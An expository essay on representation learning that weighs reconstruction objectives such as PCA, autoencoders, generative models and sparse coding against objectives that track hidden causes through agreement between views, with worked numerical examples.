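# Should a learned representation reproduce its input or track the causes behind it?

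## Two standards for a learned representation

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, usually a neural network, learns its own way of describing data. A photograph reaches the network as a long list of pixel values. Training turns that list into a smaller set of numbers that other programs can use to classify, predict or control something. Much of this training happens without labels that tell the network what the photograph shows, which makes it hard to define what it means to learn well. *Representation Learning* (2012) contrasts this with classification, which has the clear aim of making fewer mistakes, and notes that the objective used to train a representation is far removed from its eventual use.

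Researchers mainly judge a learned representation by whether its numbers are enough to reproduce the input, or by whether those numbers correspond to the things in the world that produced the input. These two standards can give different results even in a very small example.

Suppose a fixed camera photographs a table with a cup on the left or right and a lamp shining from the left or right. The four possible pictures appear equally often, and a network with two internal variables trains on them. It learns a match variable, which is 1 when the cup and lamp are on the same side and 0 otherwise, and a lamp variable, which is 1 when the lamp is on the left. Each picture has its own pair of values, so the network can reproduce all four without error. Yet neither variable alone tracks the cup, because the match variable flips when either the cup or the lamp changes sides, and the lamp variable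 depends only on the lamp.

A representation meets the reconstruction standard if the input, or the distribution of inputs, can be reproduced from it. This network meets that standard perfectly. The source-tracking standard instead requires that the variables of a representation correspond to the hidden causes of the input, which this network achieves for the lamp but not for the cup.

The input, x, is the data the learner receives, here the pixels. A hidden cause, or source, s, is a variable in the world that helped produce the input but that the learner never observes directly, such as the side the cup stands on. A latent variable, z, is part of the model. It is meant to summarise or explain the input, and it may or may not match a hidden cause. An encoder maps x to z, and a decoder maps z back to an input. A generative model describes how latent variables would produce inputs, and so assigns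 a probability to every possible input. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) distinguishes the generative model from the generative process, which is whatever really produced the data. Much of the trouble in this subject comes from confusing the two.

Researchers' test images have the same structure as the cup and the lamp, on a larger scale. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) introduced 3DIdent, a set of computer-rendered scenes that each show an object under a coloured spotlight. Each image is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, or 150,528 numbers. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) lists the ten hidden causes behind those numbers: three for the object's position, three for its rotation, and one each for the object's colour, the ground's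 colour, the spotlight's position and the spotlight's colour.

One standard, used in principal component analysis and most work on generative models, is that a representation succeeds if it preserves what is needed to rebuild the data. Another is that it should capture what lies behind the data. Favorov and Ryder (2004) take this second view in *SINBAD*, a theory of how cells in the cerebral cortex learn. They treat discovering the environmental variables behind the regularities in its input, and representing them explicitly, as a top priority of the cortex.

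The word "explicitly" matters there, because the cup network does hold the information about the cup. Anyone who reads both variables can work out where the cup is. Favorov and Ryder object to such a code because every later use of the cup's position needs that extra computation, which makes the regularities involving the cup more complex and harder, perhaps impossible, to learn.

### Two measures

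For a single picture, the obvious test of reconstruction is the squared difference between the pixels that went in and the pixels that came out. For a whole distribution of pictures the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(x) is the true probability of input x and q(x) the probability that the model gives it, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) log₂ [ p(x) / q(x) ]

which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If half of all pictures are bright and half dark, and a model gives bright ones a probability of ¾, the divergence is ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¾) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or about 0.21 bits. The cup network can score zero. Feed its decoder the four codes equally often and out come the four pictures in the right proportions.

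Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, distinguish generation, which is graded only on the distribution of the data (for example, by this divergence), from understanding, which is graded on the latent variables themselves. They say generation has made remarkable progress without understanding, and they take this as a sign that generation is the easier problem.

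Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a latent variable z and a hidden cause s,

I(z; s) = Σ p(z, s) log₂ [ p(z, s) / ( p(z) p(s) ) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. This is itself a KL divergence, between the way z and s actually occur together and the way they would if they were unrelated. If the cup is on the left half of the time, and a latent variable gives its side correctly in nine pictures out of ten whichever side that is, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. A variable that was never wrong would carry 1 bit.

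In the cup network, the match variable carries 0 bits about the cup, because the lamp is equally likely to be on either side. The lamp variable also carries 0 bits about the cup, but together the two variables carry the full bit. The result therefore depends on whether one scores the latent variables individually or as a group, and published scores do not always make that choice clear. A high score for one variable also does not show that it tracks the cup alone. A single variable with four values, one for each picture, would carry a full bit about the cup and another about the lamp. When the two causes are independent, as they are here, a variable that tracks only the cup must carry information about the cup and none about the lamp.

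### What trains a network, what grades it, and what its states are about

When the camps argue, they often conflate three things that can vary separately: the error signal that trains the network, the standard a theorist uses to judge the outcome, and what the internal states represent.

Training adjusts a network's connections to minimize a quantity called the training objective. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, write most such objectives in one form. The encoder receives some version of the input, a second component uses the latent variables to predict a target, and a loss measures the prediction error. A penalty may also push the latent variables towards a preferred structure. When the target is the input, the objective is reconstruction. In contrastive learning, the target is a related view of the same thing, which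 the network has to pick out from unrelated views without reconstructing the input.

A network can be judged by a standard other than the objective that trained it. Zimmermann and colleagues trained theirs with a contrastive loss and then tested whether it had recovered the known causes of the scenes. Li and colleagues compared objectives more systematically, keeping the structural penalty fixed while changing the rest of the objective. They used synthetic data, so they knew the causes and could score every network on how well it recovered them. They used two scores. The mean correlation coefficient pairs latent variables with causes one to one and averages the correlations, while R² measures how much of the variation in the causes the latent variables can explain.

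| Training objective | Images, 7 causes: correlation | Images: R² | Video, 57 causes: correlation | Video: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Contrastive | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Masked reconstruction (fill in hidden parts) | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The error signal clearly matters, and here the one that involves no reconstruction did best. The gap between the two kinds of score matters just as much. In the video test, the network that learned by reconstruction had an R² of 0.82 but a one-to-one correlation of only 0.25. This is roughly what happened with the cup network, on a larger scale: most of the information is present, but few variables line up with a single cause.

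Conversely, one can test how well an encoder that was not trained to reconstruct its input supports reconstruction, by freezing it, training a decoder on its latent variables, and measuring the pixel error. There are also several ways to test whether a model reproduces the data. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) examined three common criteria for image models: the average log-probability the model assigns to data, an estimate of that average based on the model's samples, and how realistic the samples look. They found that the three are largely independent in high dimensions, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

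A score based on output cannot distinguish two networks with the same output. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually visible example. Each network in the example takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so it draws one image, and the activity of any hidden unit across all the coordinates is also an image. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained another by ordinary gradient descent to draw the same skull. The outputs match, but the hidden units look nothing alike. The bred network builds its picture from orderly parts, while the trained one splits structure that should be whole into disconnected fragments and mixes unrelated pieces together.

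Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, found a similar contrast between two networks trained to draw a butterfly. They trained one with an added term that rewards hidden activity a separate network can easily compress. Its hidden units captured the butterfly's symmetry far better, though the two drawings were nearly identical. These are toy networks, and a "good" representation here is one that captures the regularities of a picture, which is not the same as having a variable for the lamp. But they do show that networks with nearly identical output can have different internal representations.

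A representation can carry information about things it does not represent. Ryder (2006), in *On thinking of kinds*, borrows the example of a tyre gauge. Its reading carries information about the pressure, temperature and volume of the air, but it represents only the pressure, because that is what it is supposed to carry information about. Ryder applies the same idea to a brain cell that has been adapting to detect cats and one day fires at a dog that looks like a cat. If cats explain the cell's success in learning, the cell represents cats, and its response to the dog is a mistake. If the cell instead represented whatever makes it fire, it would represent cats and certain dogs, and its response to this dog would be correct.

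Ryder's account is contested. Usher, in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, credits the learning theory behind it with an explicit mechanism by which cells could come to detect the sources of correlated properties, but rejects the appeal to what a cell is supposed to do. Usher instead offers an account based on categorisation performance and statistics. Knowing how a cell learns therefore does not settle what its activity means. Similarly, the match variable in the cup network might represent a relation between cup and lamp, be a failed attempt to represent the cup, or represent nothing, and its perfect reconstructions do not help decide which.

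### What the learner can check

The dispute would be much shorter if a learner could check its latent variables as easily as its output. It can check the output by subtracting the redrawn picture from the original, pixel by pixel, but it has no way to compare its latent variables with the cup itself, because it has only a picture of the cup.

The same imbalance shows up in the two measures. It may look as though KL divergence is out of reach as well, because nobody knows the true distribution p. But the formula splits into two parts:

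KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x) − Σₓ p(x) log₂ q(x)

The term to the left of the minus sign does not depend on the model, so training can ignore it. The sum on the right is the average log-probability that the model gives to real inputs, which a learner can estimate from many examples. Raising it lowers the divergence, and the learner doesn't need to know p. This method does not work directly for the mutual information between z and s, because that is an average over pairs and the learner never observes one member of each pair.

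Zero reconstruction error does not in general guarantee the right variables. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) points out that many different pairs of encoder and decoder achieve it with latent variables that differ from the true ones, a problem statisticians call identifiability. Squared pixel error also weights each visible thing by how much it changes the pixels, so a small cup counts for less than a large patch of flickering background. *Constrained latent state modeling* (2026) makes the related criticism that reconstruction objectives tend to preserve nuisance variation, such as noise and recording conditions.

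A source-tracking theorist therefore needs another way to learn the causes, and one way is to build the system that produces the data. Li and colleagues used synthetic scenes because true causes are so hard to obtain for real data. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built something closer to the camera and the lamp. It is a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, two rotating polarising filters, and a camera. The hidden causes are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. The experimenters know all five because they chose them.

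They then tried methods from three families designed to recover such causes, and none did so consistently. One method, which learns from deliberate changes to each cause, had a mean correlation coefficient of 0.89 on images from a noise-free simulator and 0.29 on photographs from the real tunnel. Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to noise in the real images. The photographs still contained enough information to recover the settings, since a simple network trained with the true settings as labels could predict them reliably from new pictures. Computing either score requires a record of the true settings, which most real image collections lack.

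## The case for reproducing the input: principal components and generative models

Reconstruction error can be measured without knowing the true causes of the input. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces each input with a few weighted sums of its numbers, and a decoder, also made of weighted sums, reconstructs the input from them. Among codes of this kind with the same number of sums, PCA gives the smallest reconstruction error.

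Dayan and Abbott (2000), in their textbook *Theoretical Neuroscience*, derive the best sums. Suppose the inputs average zero and the code keeps a single number, z = g·x, where g is a direction of length 1. The decoder returns zg, and the average squared error is

⟨|x − g(g·x)|²⟩ = ⟨|x|²⟩ − ⟨(g·x)²⟩

where the angle brackets mean an average over inputs. The first term on the right depends only on the data, so the error is smallest when z varies most. The direction that achieves this is the eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalue. (An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue here is the variance of the data along it.) A second component takes the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on.

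Now take two independent hidden causes, s₁ and s₂, each with variance 1, and two sensors that mix them:

x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂
x₂ = s₁ + 2s₂

Each sensor has variance 2² + 1² = 5, and their covariance is 2·1 + 1·2 = 4, so the covariance matrix is [[5, 4], [4, 5]]. It turns (1, 1) into (9, 9) and leaves (1, −1) as it was. The eigenvalues are therefore 9 and 1, and the components are

z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 = 3(s₁ + s₂)/√2
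z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

The first component keeps 9 of the 10 units of variance, and it is an equal mixture of the two causes. When s₁ is 1 and s₂ is 0, the sensors read (2, 1). When the causes swap values, the sensors read (1, 2). In both cases z₁ is 2.12, and from z₁ alone the decoder returns (1.5, 1.5). Adding z₂ makes the reconstruction perfect, but z₂ is the difference between the causes, so neither component tracks a single cause.

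A code that kept only s₁ would do much worse. The best reconstruction from it would be (2s₁, s₁), which misses the variance s₂ contributes, 1 unit at one sensor and 4 at the other. This loses half the total variance, while the mixture loses a tenth. When the code can hold only one number, minimising squared error therefore selects the mixture, even though it tracks neither cause.

### Linear autoencoders

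A neural network can find the same code without computing a covariance matrix. An autoencoder is a network that learns to output its own input after passing it through a middle layer, usually a narrow one. In a linear autoencoder, every unit only computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, worked out the shape of this network's whole error surface. They wrote the output as ABx, where x is the input, B is the encoder's weights and A is the decoder's. With k units in the middle layer, exactly one value of the product AB minimizes the error, and it is the projection onto the space spanned by the first k principal components. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle point, where changing the weights in some direction still lowers the error.

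The reconstruction error does not determine what each hidden unit computes. For any invertible matrix C, replacing A with AC and B with C⁻¹B leaves the output unchanged. Baldi and Hornik expected training to end with a rather random-looking C and the work spread evenly over the units, and they thought this was why earlier simulations had not revealed the link with PCA. In the sensor example, two hidden units could compute (2x₁ − x₂)/3 and (2x₂ − x₁)/3, which equal s₁ and s₂, but infinitely many other codes also have zero error, so the error gives no reason to pick this one.

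*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) proved that a penalty on the squared size of the weights removes much of this freedom, so that one can read the principal directions off the decoder. For the two sensors, those directions are still the sum and the difference, so the penalty narrows the set of solutions without bringing them closer to the causes.

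Training can fail to reach the lowest error even when the error surface has no false minima. In *A Prism Hierarchy of Learning Regimes in Large Linear Autoencoders*, Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky (2026) studied large networks whose decoder reuses the encoder's weights, and found conditions in which the starting weights leave the network stuck away from the PCA solution. In another regime, where the middle layer is much wider than the input, they could solve for each direction's learning curve separately, and the network learns a direction with nine times the variance of another nine times as fast.

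PCA does not model causes, so it is a little unfair to criticise it for missing s₁ and s₂. Its components summarise only the covariance matrix. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) found that the principal components of small patches from photographs of natural scenes looked identical to those of structured noise with the same amplitude at each spatial frequency but randomised phases.

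### Models with causes in them

A generative model does make a claim about where the data came from. Dayan and Abbott introduce the idea with an electrode that picks up spikes, the brief electrical pulses of nerve cells. Each spike yields two measurements, and the points fall into two clusters. A natural guess is that two neurons, A and B, lie within reach of the electrode. The corresponding model has a latent variable z that takes the value A or B, a share of the spikes for each neuron, and a bell-shaped cloud of measurements around each neuron's average. With q again standing for the model's probabilities, the probability of an input is a sum over everything that could have caused it:

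q(x) = Σ_z q(z) q(x | z)

Statisticians call q(z) the prior. Bayes' rule runs the model backwards, from a spike to its likely source:

q(z | x) = q(x | z) q(z) / q(x)

In the textbook's example, a spike that lands between the clusters comes out as 80% likely to be from neuron A.

The data don't show which neuron fired each spike, so the learner has to fit the clouds and assign the spikes at the same time. It starts with two badly placed clouds and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that each spike belongs to each cloud. It then moves each cloud to the average of the spikes, weighted by these probabilities, updates the cloud's width and overall share of the spikes in the same way, and repeats. After 50 rounds, the clouds in the example sit on the clusters. Which cloud ends up labeled A depends on where the clouds started.

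Dayan and Abbott say that the basic goal of generative models is to find the causes that give rise to stimuli. They share this goal with theorists who think a representation should track its sources. But with no labels or rewards to go on, Dayan and Abbott judge causes by how well those causes reproduce the inputs statistically: "If the final statistical match is good, the causes are judged trustworthy."

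The KL divergence from data to model, KL(p ‖ q), measures how far a generative model's distribution q is from the data distribution p. Maximum likelihood lowers it by raising the average log-probability that the model gives to real inputs. In this direction, the divergence averages over real inputs, so it penalizes a model heavily for giving almost no probability to inputs that occur, but only lightly for spreading some probability over inputs that never occur.

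Fitting the whole distribution can find a cause that minimizing squared error misses. Factor analysis is a generative model in which each sensor reads a weighted sum of latent variables plus its own noise, and it reduces to PCA when all the noise shrinks to zero. Dayan and Abbott compare the two on three sensors that all read the same hidden cause, which has variance 1. When the noise at each sensor has variance 0.25, both methods track the cause well. When the noise variance at one sensor is raised to 9, the first principal component shifts towards that sensor, which now has most of the variance, and with plenty of data the component's correlation with the cause falls from 0.96 to 0.38. Factor analysis models the extra variance as noise at that sensor, and its correlation falls only to 0.94.

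This example is about the strongest case for the textbook's test. Describing the inputs more fully produced a better estimate of their cause, even though no one supplied the cause. It worked because the model had the right form, with one shared cause and separate noise at each sensor. Dayan and Abbott acknowledge that the modeller chooses the form, and that the choice reflects "notions and prejudices" about what causes are like.

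### The evidence lower bound

With two neurons the sum over z has two terms. With 100 latent variables that can each be 0 or 1 it has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and Bayes' rule needs the same sum. The usual way out is a recognition model, r(z | x), which guesses the latent variables directly from the input. However good or bad the guess,

log₂ q(x) ≥ Σ_z r(z | x) log₂ q(x | z) − KL( r(z | x) ‖ q(z) )

and machine-learning researchers call the right-hand side the evidence lower bound. (Many papers write p for the model and q for the recognition model.)

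The objective's first term scores reconstruction by measuring how probable the input is given latent values drawn from the recognition model. The KL term penalizes using the latent variables, and it grows as the recognition model's distribution over latent values for that input moves away from the prior.

Suppose that two neurons fire equally often, and that 80% of neuron A's spikes are tall but only 20% of neuron B's are. Half of all spikes are then tall, so the log-probability of a tall spike is −1 bit. If a recognition model assigns each neuron a probability of 50% for every spike, its penalty for departing from the prior is zero. Its reconstruction term for a tall spike is ½ log₂ 0.8 + ½ log₂ 0.2, or −1.32 bits, so the bound is 0.32 bits too low. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 80% that a tall spike came from neuron A. If the model uses that probability, the reconstruction term rises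 to −0.72, the penalty is 0.28, and the bound is exactly −1.

The shortfall is always KL( r(z | x) ‖ q(z | x) ), the divergence between the recognition model's guess and the generative model's exact posterior. Training that raises the bound therefore makes the data more probable under the generative model, brings the recognition model closer to that posterior, or both. It never compares the inferred causes with the actual neurons. If the electrode is picking up three cells and the generative model has only two, even a recognition model that matches the posterior exactly will infer the wrong neurons.

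### Wake and sleep

The Helmholtz machine is a network with two sets of connections. Recognition connections run up from the input to the latent variables, and generative connections run back down. Hinton (2006), in *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images*, describes training it as a chicken-and-egg problem. Either set, if it were good, could supply the latent values needed to train the other, but at the start neither is. Training therefore begins with small random weights and alternates between two phases.

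In the wake phase the machine receives a real input. The recognition connections set a probability for each latent unit, and a random draw switches it on or off. The generative connections then predict the input from those latent values, and each generative weight changes by

Δg = ε z (x − x̂)

where x̂ is the prediction and ε is a small step size. Only the generative connections learn in this phase, and they learn from reconstruction error.

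In the sleep phase there is no outside input. The machine draws latent values from its prior, runs them down through the generative connections, and produces a made-up input, which Hinton calls a fantasy. The recognition connections then try to recover the latent values behind the fantasy, and each recognition weight changes by

Δw = ε x (z − ẑ)

where ẑ is the guess. For once the learner has the right values of the latent variables to hand, because it made the input from them. They are the causes of a fantasy, though, and they match the causes of a real input only to the extent that the generative model is right about the world.

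The method is also an approximation in other ways. The sleep phase averages over fantasies, although the bound requires an average over real inputs, and it swaps the two arguments of the KL divergence. Dayan and Abbott say that the general conditions under which the method converges properly are unknown. The recognition connections treat the latent variables as independent once the input is known, which is inaccurate when different causes could explain the same input. If a rumble outside could be thunder or a lorry, evidence of a lorry should make thunder less likely, but independent guesses can't express that. Variational autoencoders, a later design, raise the bound directly by adjusting the encoder and decoder together.

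### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field built their model around a different guess about causes: that any one image needs only a few of them out of a large stock. They describe an image patch as a weighted sum of features, and choose the weights aᵢ and the features φᵢ to minimise

Σ [ x − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ ]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The left-hand term is squared reconstruction error. The other term penalizes activity, with λ setting the strength of the penalty and σ a scale. One of the functions they tried for S is the absolute value. With that choice and σ = 1, the penalty before multiplying by λ is 1 for a patch that uses one feature at strength 1, and 1.41 for a patch that spreads the same total squared activity equally over two features. The penalty is also the negative logarithm of a prior under which the weights are usually near zero and occasionally large, so the full objective combines reconstruction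 with a penalty for departing from the prior, as the evidence lower bound does.

For each patch, the algorithm first holds the features fixed and finds the weights that minimize the objective function. It then adjusts the features slightly to reduce the remaining error and moves to another patch.

Olshausen and Field first tried this on artificial images whose ingredients they knew. They built one set from single pixels, another from gratings, and a third from overlapping Gabor functions, which are short striped patches that fade out at the edges. Each image had only a few strongly active ingredients. In all three sets, the learned features matched the ingredients. So a system trained to reconstruct its input while favoring few active features recovered the true causes without being given them. As with factor analysis, the prior suited the data, in this case because the experimenters had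 designed the data to fit it.

They trained 192 features on 16-by-16-pixel patches cut from ten nature photographs of the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, most features had become small oriented edges and stripes at various scales, similar to the patterns that drive many cells in the primary visual cortex. Reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance, and the average entropy of a weight had fallen from 4.6 bits to 4.0.

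Dayan and Abbott doubt that the striped patches of sparse coding are the causes of photographs, since objects are the obvious candidates. They also have a test that needs no list of true causes, which is to check whether the latent values that the recognition model infers from real data have the same distribution as the prior. The sparse coding prior makes the latent variables independent, but the values inferred from real photographs are not. A strong response from a coarse striped filter tends to come with a strong response, positive or negative, from a finer filter at the same place, because both are picking up parts of the same object. Dayan and Abbott conclude that something is wrong with looking for independent causes so early in the visual pathway, and suggest a hierarchy in which higher causes explain the dependence among lower ones.

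Chadwick (2023), in lecture slides titled *Neural Coding*, adds practical complaints. The choices of sparseness and number of latent variables are ad hoc. Training sometimes learns several copies of one filter. Unless the images are first whitened, which removes the correlations between pixels, the method just learns PCA.

With that independence test, a theorist who accepts the reconstruction standard can still discover from the inputs alone that the latent variables are wrong. Passing the test proves less, because variables that track neither cause can also pass. The principal components of the two sensors would do so if the causes were normally distributed, since the components would then be fully independent as well as uncorrelated. Independent component analysis is meant to remove this kind of rotation ambiguity by assuming that the causes have other distributions.

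### Why grade on the inputs?

The strongest argument for the reconstruction standard is still that the learner can check whether it meets it. Researchers can use the same score to train a model, compare it with a rival, and test it on inputs held back from training. Testing on held-back inputs shows whether the model has only memorised its training data. Theis and colleagues point out that a lookup table of stored training images will produce convincing pictures but have a poor average log-probability on images it has not stored.

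Hinton also argues for starting with the inputs because they contain far more to learn from than labels do. The label on a handwritten digit carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, while the image has 784 pixels. In a collection of dog pictures, the position, size, shape and colour of the dog explain the complicated correlations among the pixels, and some of these variables predict the label much more simply than the pixels do. It therefore makes sense to find variables that model the images first and attach labels later.

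Hinton tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network first learned layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 feature detectors from the images alone, with each layer modelling the activity of the one below. Hinton then adjusted the whole network using the labels. It misclassified about 1.12% of new digits, while the best published result for a network trained on labels from the start, with no built-in knowledge of image geometry, was 1.6%. This supports the claim that modelling inputs yields useful features, but it doesn't show whether any one feature stood for a slant or a loop, since a classifier can use features that mix such properties just as well.

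Reconstruction also discards little, which is useful when nobody knows how the representation will be used. An encoder that keeps only a chosen set of causes will fail at tasks that depend on anything else. Dayan and Abbott grant that abstract principles are unlikely to reveal what a learner can safely discard unless we know how it will use the representation. But they also conclude from this that modelling every aspect of an image may be needlessly hard when only some aspects matter. For example, coarsely rounding the outputs of the finest filters saves a great deal of storage and hardly changes how a picture looks. Squared error doesn't take such facts about use into account, and later work found that the features with the most pixel variance can be poor ones for perception.

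Another advantage of a generative model is that people can look at what it produces. If a model of the cup and the lamp draws the cup's shadow on the lit side, something in the model is wrong, and the picture gives a clue to what. Chadwick's slides use synthetic images this way, showing one made from pairwise pixel statistics beside one made by sparse coding.

Good pictures are weaker evidence than bad ones, as the lookup table shows, and a model with a good likelihood can still produce terrible pictures. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data* (2021) describes a model that outputs white noise 99% of the time and samples from an excellent model the rest. It gives every real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model does, so its log-probability is at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, lower per image. For an image of 150,528 numbers, the size of the rendered scenes in Zimmermann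 and colleagues' work, the loss is under 0.0001 bits per number. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that current image generators with better likelihoods often score slightly worse on a standard measure of visual realism. Modellers therefore need to look at samples as well as the likelihood to find such failures.

The most fundamental argument for reproducing the input comes from compression. An event with probability q takes −log₂ q bits to record under the best code, so the model with the highest likelihood also gives the data the shortest description. Hinton and Zemel (1996), in *Minimizing Description Length in an Unsupervised Neural Network*, derived a training objective for autoencoders from this idea. In their scheme, a sender transmits the latent values and then the correction the receiver needs to recover the input exactly. The KL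 term in the evidence lower bound is the number of bits needed for the latent values, and the negated reconstruction term is the number needed for the correction. For the tall spike, these were 0.28 and 0.72 bits. Latent variables shorten the description only if they save more bits on the correction than they take to send.

Short descriptions rarely arise by luck. Any code fixed in advance will shorten fewer than one in a thousand random bit strings by 11 or more bits, so a model that compresses new data by thousands of bits has almost certainly captured a real regularity. Chadwick connects this with the neuroscientist Horace Barlow's hypothesis that sensory systems work to reduce redundancy. Storing a model of the causes is one way to reduce it, and is also useful because an animal has to act on causes such as objects.

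The argument is sound about the regularity, but it is much weaker evidence for a particular set of variables. In the two-sensor example, if s₁ and s₂ follow bell curves, recording x₁ and x₂ separately, as if they were unrelated, wastes ½ log₂(25/9), or 0.74 bits, on every pair of readings. Recording the hidden causes instead saves all 0.74 bits, but so does recording their sum and difference.

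## The case for tracking sources: agreement between separate views

Compression alone does not favor hidden causes over mixtures of them, but a learner that receives its input in separate parts, or views, can also check where they agree. If a quantity computed from one view regularly matches a quantity computed from another, and neither view affects the other, then something in the world probably affects both. Several theories of learning therefore propose training a system to find quantities on which its views agree, without requiring it to reconstruct its input.

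### Depth from random dots

In *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms*, Becker and Hinton (1992) wanted to train a network without a teacher. Backpropagation, the usual way of adjusting the weights in a multilayer network, normally needs someone to specify the right output for each input, which is implausible as an account of how perception develops. Becker and Hinton relied instead on the assumption that different parts of the sensory input have common causes. The parts could be vision and touch, successive views of a turning object, or neighbouring patches of one image. Their simulations used neighbouring patches.

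A stereogram is a pair of pictures, one for each eye. In a random-dot stereogram, each picture on its own is a random scatter of dots, but corresponding dots sit at slightly different horizontal positions in the two pictures. The size of this shift, called the disparity, depends on how far away the surface is at that point. Depth is therefore a cause that neither picture shows by itself. The dots vary randomly from patch to patch, but the depth of a smooth surface changes little.

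The network consisted of small modules, each with one number as its output. One module received a strip of the left picture and the corresponding strip of the right picture, and its neighbour received the next pair of strips. Call their outputs d_a and d_b. The simplest way to make the outputs agree is to minimize their squared difference, but this usually fails, because both modules can settle on the same constant output whatever the input. Becker and Hinton instead maximized

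I = ½ log₂ [ V(d_a + d_b) / V(d_a − d_b) ]

where V is the variance over the training cases. The ratio is large when the outputs vary a lot but stay close to each other.

Suppose depth has a variance of 1, and each module outputs the depth plus its own noise, with a variance of 0.25. In the sum of the outputs, depth counts twice and contributes a variance of 4, while the noise contributes 0.5, for a total of 4.5. In the difference, depth cancels, leaving only the noise variance of 0.5. The ratio of the two variances is 9, so I is 1.58 bits. If the outputs were unrelated, the sum and the difference would have the same variance and I would be 0. Shrinking both outputs towards zero doesn't increase I, because it reduces both variances by the same factor.

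When the hidden signal shared by the two modules and the noise in each are normally distributed, and the noise in one module is independent of the noise in the other, I is exactly the mutual information between the signal and the average of the two outputs. The learner can calculate this without observing the signal, because each module's output gives the other a noisy measurement of it. The calculation is valid only if the modules have nothing else in common.

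The modules learned to detect relative depth accurately, although nothing in the network's design referred to a third dimension. Becker and Hinton's *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities* summarises this work and a more general version that does not assume neighbouring patches have equal depth. An extra layer predicted the depth at one patch from a weighted sum of the outputs for the two patches on each side. Training maximised agreement between this prediction and the output of the patch's own module. On surfaces whose depth followed cubic curves, the network learned the weights −0.147, 0.675, 0.656 and −0.131, close to the best possible weights for noise-free depths, which are −0.167, 0.667, 0.667 and −0.167.

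The learned weights come close to the ideal ones, for example, on a surface whose depth is the square of the distance from the middle patch. The middle has depth 0, and its four neighbours have depths 4, 1, 1 and 4. Averaging the two nearest neighbours would predict a depth of 1 for the middle, while the ideal weights predict 0 and the learned weights predict 0.22. The network had learned to detect depth and, roughly, how depth varies across a curved surface.

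Real surfaces also have edges, where depth jumps. Becker and Hinton trained another network on 1,000 stereograms with such jumps. Treating the jumps as outliers improved the predictions only modestly. They then gave the network five predictors, each with a controller that received the local depth estimates and set the probability of using that predictor. After training, one predictor suited unbroken surfaces and each of the other four suited a jump at a different position. Most of the controllers worked by comparing the depths of neighbouring patches, so they detected edges in depth. The network now represented two kinds of hidden fact about the scene, depth and the positions of depth edges, and it computed the second from the first.

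### Agreement over time

Pixel values are a poor guide to whether two images have similar causes. In *A Canonical Microfunction For Learning Perceptual Invariances*, Stone gives the example of a textured object that turns slightly. Individual pixels can change a great deal as the texture moves across the image, while two images with similar pixels may show the object in quite different orientations. Grouping images by pixel distance would therefore often group the wrong ones. But images that follow each other in time usually show an object in nearly the same position, so Stone looked for quantities that change slowly even while the pixels change fast.

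Stone's network has a single output, and training maximizes

F = log (V / U)

where U measures how far the output strays from its own recent average, and V how far it strays from its long-run average. A constant output would make V as well as U zero, so it is no solution. The inputs were 1,000 pairs of five-pixel images in which the disparity rose and fell smoothly, never exceeding one pixel. After 800 passes through this sequence, the correlation between the output and the disparity was 0.977.

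A network could score well here by learning something that happened to correlate with disparity in those images. To rule this out, Stone froze the weights and tried new images. The correlation was 0.921 on a sequence with randomly varying disparity, and 0.91 on a stereogram of a square standing out from its background. Without the layer of hidden units, no correlation exceeded 0.01 in ten attempts. Disparity isn't a weighted sum of pixel values, so a network that can compute only weighted sums can't find it, whatever it is trained to maximize.

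Eglen, Stone and Barrow (1996), in *Learning Perceptual Invariances*, applied the same rule across space, so that the output varied little between neighbouring patches but a lot over the whole image. Their best network reached a correlation of 0.91 on new two-dimensional stereograms. They report that Becker's method, with a similar network, learned disparity only if earlier training had already brought the hidden units into agreement, or if the modules shared weights in a particular way. They suggest that Becker's original objective may therefore not be the best one for extracting disparity. But their own network used the same weights for every patch, so their results don't show that their objective works without similar help.

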